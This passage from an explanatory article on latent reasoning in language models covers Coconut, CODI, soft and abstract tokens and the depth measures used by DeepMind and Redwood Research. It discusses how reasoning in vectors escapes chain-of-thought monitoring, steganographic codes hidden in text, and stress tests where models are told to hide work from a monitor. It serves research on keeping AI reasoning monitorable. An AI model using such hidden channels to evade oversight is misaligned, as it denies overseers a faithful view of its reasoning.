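| Same curriculum, blank pause tokens as thoughts | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |
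| Same curriculum, no thoughts | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |

Written reasoning scored 8.8 percentage points higher than Coconut on maths, but took about three times as long (0.26 seconds per problem against 0.09). Coconut matched written reasoning on ProntoQA with a tenth of the tokens, and scored almost 20 points higher on ProsQA.

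The continuous thoughts contributed little to Coconut's ProsQA result, the one people usually cite in its favour. A model trained on the same curriculum without continuous thoughts scored 95.5%, so nearly all of the improvement came from gradually removing the written steps. GSM8k is the only one of the three benchmarks where the thoughts made a large difference, raising the score from 21.6% to 34.1%.

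On GSM8k, accuracy rose as the number of thoughts per step went from zero to one and then two, but three made training unstable and slightly lowered accuracy. Coconut's benefit also shrank in larger models. Llama 3.2-3B scored 26.0% when answering immediately and 31.7% with one thought per step, while Llama 3-8B improved only from 42.2% to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to switch to vectors because they have had so much training on language.

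These results are from 2024, on small models and easy problems. Some later work followed up the suggestion that models should learn latent reasoning during pretraining. *Pretraining LLM with Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes a model that produces a latent thought before each new token of ordinary text, so it can learn without written solutions. Other researchers tested the original paper's boldest claim, that a continuous thought can explore several possibilities at once.

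### Several next steps in one vector

A model that reasons in words has to commit to one next step at a time. Hao and colleagues claim that a continuous thought can keep several steps open, which lets the model explore all the options one level at a time, a method called breadth-first search.

The evidence comes from interrupting the model. The curriculum had taught it to continue in words after any number of thoughts, so the researchers could stop it early and look at the probability of each category it might write next. In one problem, the most likely category after one thought was lempus, with a probability of only 0.33. After two thoughts, the model gave 0.87 to rorpus, which is reached through a different category, grimpus. A model that followed its best first guess would have stayed with lempus. Across the test problems, the probabilities were generally more spread out after the first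 thought than after the second.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. An ordinary model also gives several words substantial probability before it samples one, without necessarily exploring them all. Hao and colleagues also don't report this measurement for the versions without thoughts, which did almost as well on ProsQA.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that parallel search in a single vector is at least possible. They constructed a two-layer transformer in which each thought is a sum of the embeddings of everything the search has reached so far:

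thought after c steps = (1/√|V_c|) × Σ u_v, summed over every v in V_c

Here V_c is the set of points within c steps of the start, |V_c| is the number of points in it, and u_v is the embedding of point v. The factor in front keeps the vector's length at 1.

A ProsQA problem shows how this works. The model has to say whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Tom is a terpus and also a dumpus, and the other rules say, for example, that every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus. Zhu and colleagues' construction would build up these thoughts:

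| Thoughts | What the vector adds | Weight of each item |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | Tom | 1.00 |
| 1 | terpus, dumpus | 0.58 |
| 2 | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus | 0.38 |
| 3 | yerpus, lempus | 0.33 |

The first layer collects the two halves of each rule, such as "terpus" and "brimpus", at one position. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every rule whose first half it already contains and adds the second half. A final step removes noise and makes the weights equal. After three thoughts, lempus has a weight of 0.33 and scrompus has 0, so the model answers lempus. A written chain of thought would have to pick terpus or dumpus first, and dumpus is a dead end.

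The number of thoughts this construction needs grows with the graph's diameter, roughly the largest number of steps between two connected points. For a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its reasoning, the best known method needs a number of written steps that grows with the square of the number of points, though nobody has proved that written reasoning can't do better. The construction also gives every category its own direction in the vector, so the vector needs at least as many dimensions as there are categories.

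Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA problems, and it solved nearly all of them with continuous thoughts. With written reasoning, a two-layer model solved about 75% and a twelve-layer model solved 83%, where guessing would give 50%. The trained model's attention matched the construction fairly well. At the first thought, its attention scores averaged 2.12 for rules it could already apply and 0.04 for rules it couldn't. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) uses the same kind of graph problem to study how training produces these mixed states.

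Models that have already learned language behave differently. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) trained GPT-2 and three newer small models with Coconut's method, then removed the thoughts at test time. Accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one percentage point, and for GPT-2 it stayed at 99.0%. In the hidden states, the final answer was already the leading candidate before the first thought, and it remained so. The models had apparently found a shortcut that gave the answer in a single pass, and then copied that answer from thought to thought.

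The models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch did depend on their thoughts. Without the thoughts, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. These models also kept several possible next steps in the vector. Width mattered more than depth, as the theory suggests. Among models with about 15 million parameters, a two-layer model with 768-number vectors scored 96.0%, compared with 72.4% for a twelve-layer model with 320-number vectors.

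Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think pretraining partly explains the difference. Predicting the next word trains a model to settle on one token in its last layers, and they saw this tendency grow steadily during pretraining. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) makes a related argument from chess experiments, that a latent reasoner's ability comes more from its trained weights than from using its thoughts as a scratchpad.

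There is good evidence for parallel search in small models trained from scratch on graph puzzles, but little in pretrained language models. This is only mildly reassuring for monitoring, because the problems were easy enough to solve in a single pass, without latent thoughts. We can infer little from that about how a model would use those thoughts on problems that a single pass can't solve.

### How much the loop could hide

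Coconut matters for monitoring even if its thoughts never hold more than one option, because the model no longer has to put its reasoning into words between passes. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so six thoughts let it run a chain of dependent steps through seven passes, or 84 layers, without writing any step down.

For a transformer that uses continuous thoughts, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the opaque serial depth at

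O(L × T_cot × (log T + log D))

where T_cot is the number of thoughts and, as before, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of the hidden state. This is the depth of one ordinary pass multiplied by the number of thoughts. With Gemma 3 1B's upper bound of 4,490 steps per pass, 1,000 thoughts would give

4,490 × 1,000 = 4,490,000

With 1,000 written words instead, the depth would stay at about 4,490. The 4.5 million figure assumes that nobody can read the thoughts. If people could reliably read each one, the depth would return to that of a single pass.

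The jump is just as large under the rules Sheffield and colleagues use, which give 1,954 steps for one pass of the same model. They report that no open model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000. A version of Gemma 3 1B that reasoned in vectors would exceed that after nine thoughts, even though it is tiny by current standards.

Reasoning in vectors also increases bandwidth. One of Gemma's hidden states has room for 18,432 bits, about 1,000 times as many as the 18 bits a token can hold.

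A model may use only a small part of these capacities. Many slightly different vectors will have the same effect on the next pass, and some of the bits only record rounding errors. The network also has to learn to put information into the vector and get it out again. The GPT-2 model that lost no accuracy without its thoughts had 768 numbers available at every step and apparently didn't need any of them. Text also falls short of its limit, since a predictable word carries much less than 18 bits.

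### Why the thoughts need not keep a human meaning

A network learns through backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to calculate gradients. These measure how a small change to each number in the computation would affect the loss. In an ordinary reasoning model, gradients can't pass back through a sampled word, because a choice of word can't change slightly. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by making whole successful attempts more likely, and those attempts consist of words that already had meanings from pretraining.

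A continuous thought is a list of numbers, and gradients pass through it. Suppose slightly increasing the 412th number in h₃ would make the model more likely to answer 300. Training will then push the model to increase that number, whatever it represented before. Training also has no loss on the thoughts themselves, so it doesn't directly reward the model for keeping them close to anything a person would recognise.

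Sheffield and colleagues expect backpropagation to change such states in ways that have no human meaning, and they expect this effect to be much larger than the effect of reinforcement learning on text. They therefore don't count a point in the computation as readable if training has sent gradients back through it.

Coconut keeps one indirect connection to human reasoning. During the middle stages of training, the thoughts have to help the model predict the remaining written steps, which probably encourages the model to represent some of the same quantities that a written solution would contain. But this connection disappears in the final stage, when only the answer is left to predict, and a method that didn't need written solutions wouldn't have it.

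The computer scientist Luke Zettlemoyer makes a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*. Models that learn from text pick up patterns of reasoning that people have written down. If they reason without words, they may develop patterns that people can't follow, and he adds that many of these may not be useful.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

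For a long time, slow training discouraged developers from replacing written reasoning with vectors. Transformers became dominant partly because they can learn from every position in a text at once, which a loop like Coconut's prevents. If every position depended on the final hidden state of the previous position, a text of 8,192 tokens would take 8,192 sequential passes.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, found a much cheaper way to train such a loop. Their model, which Microsoft researchers helped develop, still samples a token at every step and writes ordinary text. But the next input combines that token with the last hidden state:

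next input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

Here h is the last hidden state, e is the embedding of the sampled token, and W_H and W_G are matrices the model learns. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. The token thus determines 1,536 values that set how much of each part of the hidden state gets through.

To train the model, Wang and colleagues run an ordinary pass over the whole text. They then shift the resulting hidden states one position to the right, combine them with the tokens, and run the network over every position again. Each extra pass lets information travel one token further through these shifted states. They use two or three passes, whereas exact training would require thousands.

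They also save the extra passes for late in training. In one schedule, 75% of the training used a single pass, 22% used two and 3% used three. The total computation is

0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28

times that of ordinary training. Using three passes for the whole last quarter raises this to 1.5. Since the first three quarters are completely ordinary, a developer could start from a partly trained standard model.

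The method is still somewhat fragile. A model trained with at most two passes became unstable when the researchers ran the loop for longer. Adding the 3% of three-pass training fixed this for a model trained on 200 billion tokens, which remained stable for 1,000 passes. The same schedule failed at 400 billion tokens until the researchers lengthened the three-pass stage or used four passes. Wang and colleagues don't know why so few passes are enough.

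All their main models have about a billion parameters. The table compares one of these, trained on 400 billion tokens with 1.5 times the usual computation, with ordinary transformers. All the models in the table had further training to follow instructions. GSM8K and MATH-500 test maths, and HumanEval and MBPP test programming.

| Test | New model, loop off | New model, loop on | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
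|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 68.1% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 45.7% | 46.4% | 44.9% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.2% | 41.4% | 40.3% | 41.9% |

Turning on the loop raised the same model's scores by 0.7 to 3.6 points and slowed its text generation by only about 2%. Processing the question twice before answering raised its GSM8K score further, to 73.1%. The comparison with the ordinary 400-billion-token model slightly favors the new model, because training it took as much computation as training an ordinary model on 600 billion tokens. But getting more out of the same data is still valuable for a developer who is short of good text.

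Coconut replaced written reasoning and did worse at maths as a result. The full-bandwidth transformer keeps written reasoning and adds a hidden channel alongside it. Its gains are modest, but developers have more incentive to adopt it than Coconut because they don't have to give up anything that already works.

Some reasoning may move into that channel. Before instruction training, the model often wrote shorter solutions with the loop on when it was given problems without worked examples. The effect was weaker after instruction training, perhaps because the solutions it trained on came from ordinary written reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the text might stay short if developers instead used reinforcement learning on the model's own solutions, but they haven't tested this.

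They also say that the loop adds no asymptotic depth when the model writes. Sheffield and colleagues count the design as very deep because they are measuring something different. An ordinary model that writes 1,000 tokens also performs 1,000 passes in sequence, so its total depth is about the same, but every link between its passes goes through a word. In the full-bandwidth transformer, which has 24 layers, a chain of computation can run through all 1,000 passes, or 24,000 layers, without going through any written word.

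An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that their model makes little use of such long chains. They tried to reconstruct the model's internal state from the text alone for four maths solutions, which averaged 420 tokens. Three passes over the whole text were enough to reproduce the state with an error of just over 1%, and the reconstructed state led to the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. Three passes can carry information only a few tokens along the hidden channel, so longer hidden chains can't have mattered much in these solutions.

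That may be due more to the training than to the design. The model was trained with only a few passes, and the four maths problems it was given required little hidden calculation. In a separate test, the model had to track eight variables that the text kept overwriting. Running the loop through the whole text made the right value easier to find in the hidden states than running it only at the end. Training a larger model on long tasks, with rewards only for the result, would create a stronger incentive to learn to use the channel.

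The current loop is incompatible with a common method of speeding up models by predicting several tokens at once. Reinforcement learning would also be harder when the text comes from a different version of the model, because the text's probability depends on hidden states that it doesn't record. Wang and colleagues propose reusing stored states or approximating them with a few passes, but they haven't trained a model using either method. They acknowledge that their design makes chain-of-thought monitoring harder, and suggest building monitors that read the hidden states directly.

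## Deciding which intermediate steps count as readable

A model's depth figure can change a thousandfold depending on whether its continuous thoughts count as readable by people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that "interpretable" has no precise technical definition. They suggest instead checking whether a reader can answer questions using only the intermediate step, and looking at what training pushed that step to become.

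Deciding whether a step is readable requires a method for turning it into text. A written chain of thought is already text. For a hidden state, one option is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a state from the middle of the network and lists the words that score highest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat checking that the resulting text is coherent and covers the expected reasoning as only a sanity check.

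### Questions with known answers

Someone who understands a step should be able to answer questions about it. Researchers can rarely check independently what a step contains, but they can know facts about the whole run, such as whether they planted a hint in the prompt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore propose giving a reader only the step and asking about one of these facts. OpenAI's monitorability tests use questions about whether someone altered the prompt, which reasoning steps led to the answer, and whether the response has a certain property.

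A reader's wrong answer about a step doesn't prove that the step is unreadable, because the step may not contain the information needed to answer. Someone who sees only the line "9 × 62 = 558" can't tell whether the model went on to add its partial products correctly, even though the line is clear.

Stress tests avoid this problem by giving a model a task it can solve only by writing out its work, and telling it to hide that work from a monitor. If the model still solves the task, the work must be somewhere in the text, so a monitor that misses it has failed to understand the text. So far, models have struggled to evade monitors in this way. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers are capable in principle of undetectable steganography (hiding a message in innocent-looking text), and they expect that fine-tuning a model to do it would eventually work. A good result is therefore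 evidence only about the trained model that was tested, since the same architecture might allow a model trained differently to hide its work.

### What training pushes a step to become

Pretraining teaches models to use words in their ordinary senses, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this fact to derive two conditions for a readable step. Training should have directly pushed the step to imitate human text or to look good to human judges, and any other incentives should be weak. An incentive that works against ordinary language is worse than one unrelated to language.

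They apply these conditions to six kinds of step, roughly from most to least readable:

| Step | Link to human text | Other incentives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought of a model trained only on text and to follow instructions | Direct | Very weak | Readable |
| Drafts of a text diffusion model, which writes all its words at once and then revises them | Direct | None in the usual training | Readable |
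| Chain of thought of a reasoning model | Direct, from pretraining | Rewards for solving tasks | Probably still readable, but much more reinforcement learning could change this |
| Mixtures of several possible next words | Inherited from the words | None, if training stays the same | Readable, but possibly harder to use |
| Continuous thoughts | Depends on the training | Often usefulness alone | Depends on the training |
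| Ordinary hidden states | None | Usefulness to later layers | Unreadable by default |

The argument from training has a gap. People sometimes record experimental results without understanding the physical laws behind them, and a model that learns from those results could learn regularities that no human reader would recognise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who point this out, expect the effect to be small enough to ignore.

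### Rewording the reasoning

When several incentives have shaped a step, knowing those incentives may not be enough to tell whether people can understand it. Researchers can test the step by rewording it without changing its meaning to a human reader, then checking whether the model still performs as well. For example, a model could record one bit of information by choosing a numbered list over a bulleted one, and use that bit later. Rewording the text would probably erase that bit.

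In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger (2025) tried this with 10,000 correct maths solutions from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase the solutions, then fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the paraphrases and another on the originals. The two copies scored almost the same on MATH, a set of competition problems. Models trained to skip the reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the written solutions clearly mattered.

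Anthropic repeated the experiment in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The versions retrained on original and on paraphrased reasoning again scored almost the same on maths, at about 86.4%, according to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

In the discussion below the 2025 post, Roger gives a rough upper limit on how much hidden reasoning the first experiment could have missed. If rewording broke at least a fifth of any hidden code, the code could account for at most five times the difference between the two copies, or about 7 percentage points, while written reasoning as a whole contributed more than 50. The one-fifth figure is a guess based on reading the paraphrases. A measured difference of 5 points would raise the limit to 25, about half the contribution of the reasoning, and Roger says such a result would be very concerning.

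The test can mislead in both directions. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) points out that equal scores could mean either that there was no hidden code or that the code survived the rewording. If a paraphraser turned every numbered list into a bulleted one and vice versa, a model could learn the code in reverse. To make this less likely, Roger told the paraphraser to standardise the formatting and sampled its output with some randomness. Codes that arise by accident during reinforcement learning may also be easier to destroy than the ones researchers build for tests.

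Lower scores don't prove that the original text contained a code, because the paraphrased text may just be harder to learn from. Roger's less consistent paraphrases, which Claude produced in separate chunks, led to slightly worse results. Some of the published paraphrases also change the meaning. In one solution, the model correctly finds that csc 330° is −2 and then writes "Let me double-check this computation." The paraphrase adds "This is wrong" before the same check. A model trained on many such sentences could lose accuracy even if the originals contained no code.

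A more direct test would reword each paragraph while the model is still reasoning, so that the model sees only the paraphrase. But in an exploratory experiment, Roger found that asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy by 7%, even without any rewording. The rewording would also have to be frequent, because Sheffield and colleagues note that a model could otherwise reason in code for several paragraphs and then state the result in plain words, which would survive the paraphrase.

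All these versions of the test require putting new content back into the model. That is easy with text, but researchers have to translate a vector into words, reword them, and turn the new words back into a vector the model can use. This may be impossible for some architectures, in which case researchers can't run the test.

### When a translation is good enough

These tests suggest three conditions for an adequate translation. Suppose a translator turns one of Coconut's thoughts about John's lawn into "the grass takes 4 months to grow back".

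1. The translation has to answer the questions that matter to the reader. The test needs questions whose answers the translator couldn't have worked out from the original problem, since a clever translator could calculate the 4 months without looking at the vector at all.
2. It has to leave out nothing that the model relies on. To check this, researchers can turn the sentence back into a vector, put it in place of the original and see whether the model still answers 300. If the model now fails, either the sentence was incomplete or the conversion back was poor.
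3. Its words have to carry their ordinary meaning. If "regrowth takes a third of a year" works as well as the first sentence, the model is probably using what the sentence means. If only the first wording works, the words may be acting as a code.

A translation can meet one condition and fail another. A summary could contain the answer to every question a monitor asks and still leave out a plan the model is following. A string of random-looking words could restore the vector perfectly and mean nothing to a reader. Rewording can also miss some codes because it preserves meaning. If a model consistently used "good" to mean "bad", replacing "good" with a synonym would change nothing. Sheffield and colleagues think a model is unlikely to arrive at a sophisticated scheme of that kind by chance, but a developer could also train a small network to store arbitrary data in the content of made-up sentences.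 Questions with known answers could expose either scheme.

Even a perfect translation of every step might not show how the model got from one to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a text diffusion model whose first draft says "The answer is 8" and whose next draft says "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the model changed its best guess, but not why. An ordinary chain of thought usually includes the reason, because models learned to reason from people who wrote their reasons down. Opaque serial depth doesn't capture this difference, because it treats readable points the same whether they contain an argument or only guesses.

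### A rule that works before training

Question tests and paraphrase tests need a trained model. Sheffield and colleagues of Redwood Research wanted a rule that a developer could apply earlier, knowing only the architecture, the training plan and how the system will run. They started from DeepMind's argument about training and replaced the judgement about competing incentives with more definite conditions. They call a step natural-language-rooted, or NL-rooted, if it meets all of these:

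- The step began as an output that pretraining had taught the model to produce in imitation of human material. This includes code, images and audio as well as prose.
- Its output space has not grown. Virtually every token must have acquired its meaning in pretraining, apart from a few with a meaning that people assigned, such as a marker for the end of a text.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data.
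- Training has not sent gradients back through the step.

Sheffield and colleagues think the first three conditions probably imply the fourth, but they state it separately because they consider it so important.

Under the condition about other kinds of data in Redwood's rule, text doesn't count as readable if training has shaped it to encode vectors. Otherwise, a developer could satisfy the rule by turning a model's final hidden state into a long block of text, then turning the text back into a vector and feeding it to the next pass. Every pass would end in text, but if the text restored the vector almost perfectly, the system would work just like one that feeds vectors back directly. Translators that learn to reconstruct activations make this design realistic.

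### One model, several depths

NLS depth is the longest chain of computation that passes through no NL-rooted step. For a standard transformer in which every layer attends to the whole text, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

where L, D and T are again the number of layers, the length of the hidden state and the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B at its maximum text length, the formula gives

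26 × (4 × 11 + 15 + 17) = 26 × 76 = 1,976

The detailed count comes to 73 steps for each of the 22 short-window blocks, 79 for each of the four that attend to the whole text, and 32 for producing the token:

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

The two results are so close partly because errors cancel out. The formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole text, which makes the estimate too high, but it also assumes a narrower feed-forward network than Gemma's and leaves out the final 32 steps.

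DeepMind's hand count for the same model was 4,490, although both groups treat Gemma's tokens as readable. The two methods use different units, so mixing their figures can mislead. For instance, DeepMind's calculator gives 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, which doesn't contradict Redwood's finding that no open model that reasons in words exceeds 17,000. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, applying the same rules to both models and making the same effort to find a shallow circuit for each.

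Even within one definition, a high figure can be harmless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, runs two long normalisation procedures in each of its 61 layers. Each procedure adds 100 steps, for a total of

61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200

But each one takes in only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't do dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the model's high score to a flaw in their definition.

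They defend the measure mainly as a way to detect very large jumps in depth. In open models, depth has grown with roughly the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If that continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to rise by about 22% a year. A thousandfold increase would then take about 34 years, whereas a model that switched to 1,000 continuous thoughts would make the same increase immediately.

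### Mixtures of words

DeepMind and Redwood disagree about soft tokens, which lie between words and free vectors. In the method of Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, the model doesn't pick a next token but uses the probabilities of all the tokens to mix their embeddings:

next input = Σ pₖ e(k), summed over every token k

Here pₖ is the probability of token k and e(k) is its embedding. If the model gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "let" 0.4, the next input is 60% of the vector for "so" plus 40% of the vector for "let". The final answer still consists of ordinary words.

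The method needs no training, but the model was never trained on such mixtures, and its output can break down, for example into repetition, if it reasons with them for too long. Zhang and colleagues therefore end the reasoning once the model has been very confident for several steps in a row. On average across four maths and science tests, their method raised the accuracy of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, from 83.8% to 86.3% and shortened its reasoning by 11.6%. They also report that the reasoning remained highly readable.

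In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the same code on a different set of eight tests, half of them the same kind of maths contest problems, and got a worse result. QwQ-32B averaged 80.1% with soft tokens and 82.4% with ordinary sampling, and two other models also did worse with soft tokens.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B. At each step, they gave the model the mixture, the most likely token alone, or the second most likely token alone, and compared its next predictions. The mixture and the most likely token led to almost identical predictions, while the second token usually led to very different ones. With a 60–40 mixture of two words, both continuations were present in the first two or three layers, but the first word's continuation soon dominated.

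Putting the translation of a soft token back into the model tests how much the translation leaves out. When the translation is the likeliest word, the model's next prediction barely changes, so the translation leaves out very little. Over a long chain of reasoning, however, the small differences added up, and the soft-token version gradually drifted from the text the model would have written by always choosing its likeliest word.

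Brown-Cohen and colleagues at DeepMind cite this study in support of counting soft tokens as readable. Mixtures could in principle make monitoring much harder, since 100 steps that each kept only two candidate words would allow 2¹⁰⁰ different sentences, but few of those paths seem to matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood count soft tokens as unreadable because pretraining never gave mixtures a meaning. A chain of 1,000 soft tokens has the depth of one pass if they count as readable, and 1,000 times that depth if they don't.

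DeepMind's verdict fits the evidence better for models not trained with soft tokens, but it may not hold for long. Wu and colleagues found that soft tokens outperformed ordinary sampling when randomness was added to the mixtures, but their evidence that one word dominates comes from mixtures without added randomness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues based their verdict partly on the training staying the same, whereas *SofT-GRPO* (2025) trains models to reason with soft tokens through reinforcement learning. A developer who adopted soft tokens would have good reason to train them, so Redwood's stricter treatment makes sense for a rule that has to apply in advance.

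### Invented tokens

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, trained a model to reason in tokens that are still discrete but have no human meaning. They added 64 new tokens to the model's vocabulary, with labels such as A, F and BB and random embeddings. The model reasons in sequences of up to 128 of them before it answers in words. They call this Abstract Chain-of-Thought.

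In one example, a car drives from A to B at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour and returns at 80 km/h, taking 4 hours in all. An ordinary chain of thought sets up the equation d/60 + 0.5 + d/80 = 4 and finds a distance of 120 km. The abstract version is "C AE F A BB D G BA H AC B AD F", followed by the same answer.

The new tokens mean nothing at first, so the model needs a warm-up, which has two phases. In one, it is given the problem, a written solution, a series of abstract tokens and the answer, but the positions that produce the answer can't attend to the written solution. Anything useful in the solution has to reach the answer through the hidden states at the abstract tokens. In the other, the model produces abstract tokens from the problem alone and trains on them together with the correct answer. After three rounds of both phases, reinforcement learning rewards abstract sequences that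 lead to good responses.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B reached 90.8% using an average of 144 tokens, including the response. The same model with written reasoning and reinforcement learning reached 92.6% using 1,671 tokens. A developer could therefore use over 90% fewer tokens and lose less than two points.

The model does use the order of the abstract tokens. In a separate test, shuffling them lowered its accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%. Ramji and colleagues see this as evidence that the model has learned to combine the tokens in a structured way. But the model kept most of its accuracy, and the test doesn't show what the tokens mean. In a follow-up post, Ramji and colleagues say they have no way yet to monitor this reasoning in terms people can understand. Researchers can compare the tokens' embeddings, but they can't easily tell what a token is doing in a particular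 context.

Abstract tokens don't count as readable under either approach. They have no meaning in human text, they were trained only to be useful, and nobody can answer questions by reading them. Under Redwood's rule, they expand the output space, so 128 of them multiply the depth of a pass by 128.

A narrow channel isn't enough to make a step readable. An abstract token chosen from a set of 64 carries at most 6 bits, a third of what a Gemma token can carry, but only the Gemma token is a word. Sheffield and colleagues considered counting any sufficiently narrow channel as readable. That definition would be easier to apply, but it would give abstract tokens the same low depth as English. They note that vectors may give developers a large advantage well before abstract tokens do, so the simpler rule might still catch the designs developers are most likely to use.

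### Memories and weight updates

Information can also pass between steps outside the chain of thought. Both groups count stored vectors towards depth, but not notes in plain text. Sheffield and colleagues apply the same principle to a model that summarises its own reasoning when it runs out of space, and to groups of models that send each other messages. For people who want to measure only fast hidden reasoning, they also mention a possible exception for very slow loops, such as one that stores and reads a vector once a day or once a week.

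With test-time training, a model updates its own weights while it works on a task. These updates can carry information from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of a later one. In an extreme version, an update could copy the final hidden state into weights that the first layer uses at the next token, which would amount to feeding that state back into the model. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count these updates towards depth. DeepMind's conditions also suggest that the updates don't count as readable, since no one trains them to imitate human text.

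How worrying the updates are depends on what shaped them. In dynamic evaluation, the simplest form, the model takes a small training step to predict the text it is reading. This adds depth if the model is generating its own reasoning, but not if people or other models wrote the text. Sheffield and colleagues say a reasonable alternative definition could exempt even the model's own reasoning, because nothing has trained the model to use the updates for reasoning.

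Other methods use an outer training loop to adjust the model's initial weights so that its later updates will be as useful as possible. This requires sending gradients back through the updates. Sheffield and colleagues consider these methods much closer to reasoning in vectors, though less dangerous if the updates are infrequent. They don't count ordinary training between tasks, because they regard it as something the company does to the model and not as part of the model's reasoning.

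### Text that becomes garbled

Redwood's rule is stricter than DeepMind's on soft tokens but more lenient on text that has lost its meaning. Suppose long reinforcement learning leaves a model writing fragments that no one can follow. These would fail DeepMind's first test because a reader could not answer questions from them, and the strong influence of the task rewards would count against them under its second approach. Under Redwood's rule, they would still be NL-rooted, and the model's depth would not change.

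Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately because no one can tell before training how garbled a model's text will become, and a rule that depended on this couldn't guide the decision to train. For the same reason, NLS depth stays the same if a developer trains a model to skip written steps and do more work within each pass, even though a monitor then has less to read.

They considered requiring the text to stay legible, but weakly believe this would be a bad idea. Developers would then have a reason to train the chain of thought directly to look like clean English, and the model might learn to write that way even when the text no longer reflected its reasoning. Without this requirement, two models can have the same NLS depth even if one writes clearly and the other writes gibberish, and telling them apart requires testing the finished models.

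## What can be read from the vectors of Coconut and CODI

The simplest way to translate a continuous thought is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. At the end of every pass, a language model compares its last hidden state with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary:

score of token k = u_k · h

Here h is the hidden state after a final rescaling, u_k is the stored vector for token k, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. Coconut doesn't use these scores while it reasons, but researchers can calculate them and list the highest-scoring tokens. The list shows what the model would probably have written at that point if it had been writing tokens.

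Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, used the lens on a copy of GPT-2 trained with Coconut. In one of their problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The model correctly answers that this took her 70 minutes. The lens gives these tokens:

| State | Three highest-scoring tokens |
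|---|---|
| h₁ | answer marker; 3; 10 |
| h₂ | 30; 30 with a space before it; 20 |
| h₃ | end of text; full stop; "whereas" |
| h₄ | answer marker; 5; 8 |
| h₅ | 40; 40 with a space before it; 44 |
| h₆ | answer marker; 30; end of text |
| State after h₆ | 70 with a space before it; 70; 74 |

A reader can make out the whole solution: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. But the reader has to supply the multiplication and plus signs, because these models rarely represent operators in a form the lens picks up. The lens also works one token at a time, so it can miss decimals and long numbers.

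### CODI and its written teacher

Coconut's training starts with a model that writes its solutions and removes the written steps in stages. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, kept the written solutions throughout. Their method trains one model on two tasks at once. In the teacher task, the model writes out a solution and then answers. In the student task, it produces a fixed number of continuous thoughts and then answers. The loss has three parts:

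loss = α × teacher loss + β × student loss + γ × difference between hidden states

The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. The last part, called distillation, compares the student's hidden states with the teacher's at a single token just before the answer, and training adjusts only the student to reduce the difference. As in Coconut, the thoughts have no targets of their own, but they have to leave the model in roughly the state that a written solution would produce. CODI also passes each thought through a small extra network before feeding it back.

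In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests on GSM8k, GPT-2 scored 42.2% with CODI and 41.6% with written reasoning, so CODI, unlike Coconut, matched written reasoning on these problems.

### Stopping the thoughts early

In a study presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed their thoughts. They compared GPT-2 models that used Coconut, CODI or written reasoning with ones that answered immediately. Each method had a separate model for each of three datasets, GSM8k, ProntoQA and ProsQA. The Coconut and CODI models had six thoughts per problem.

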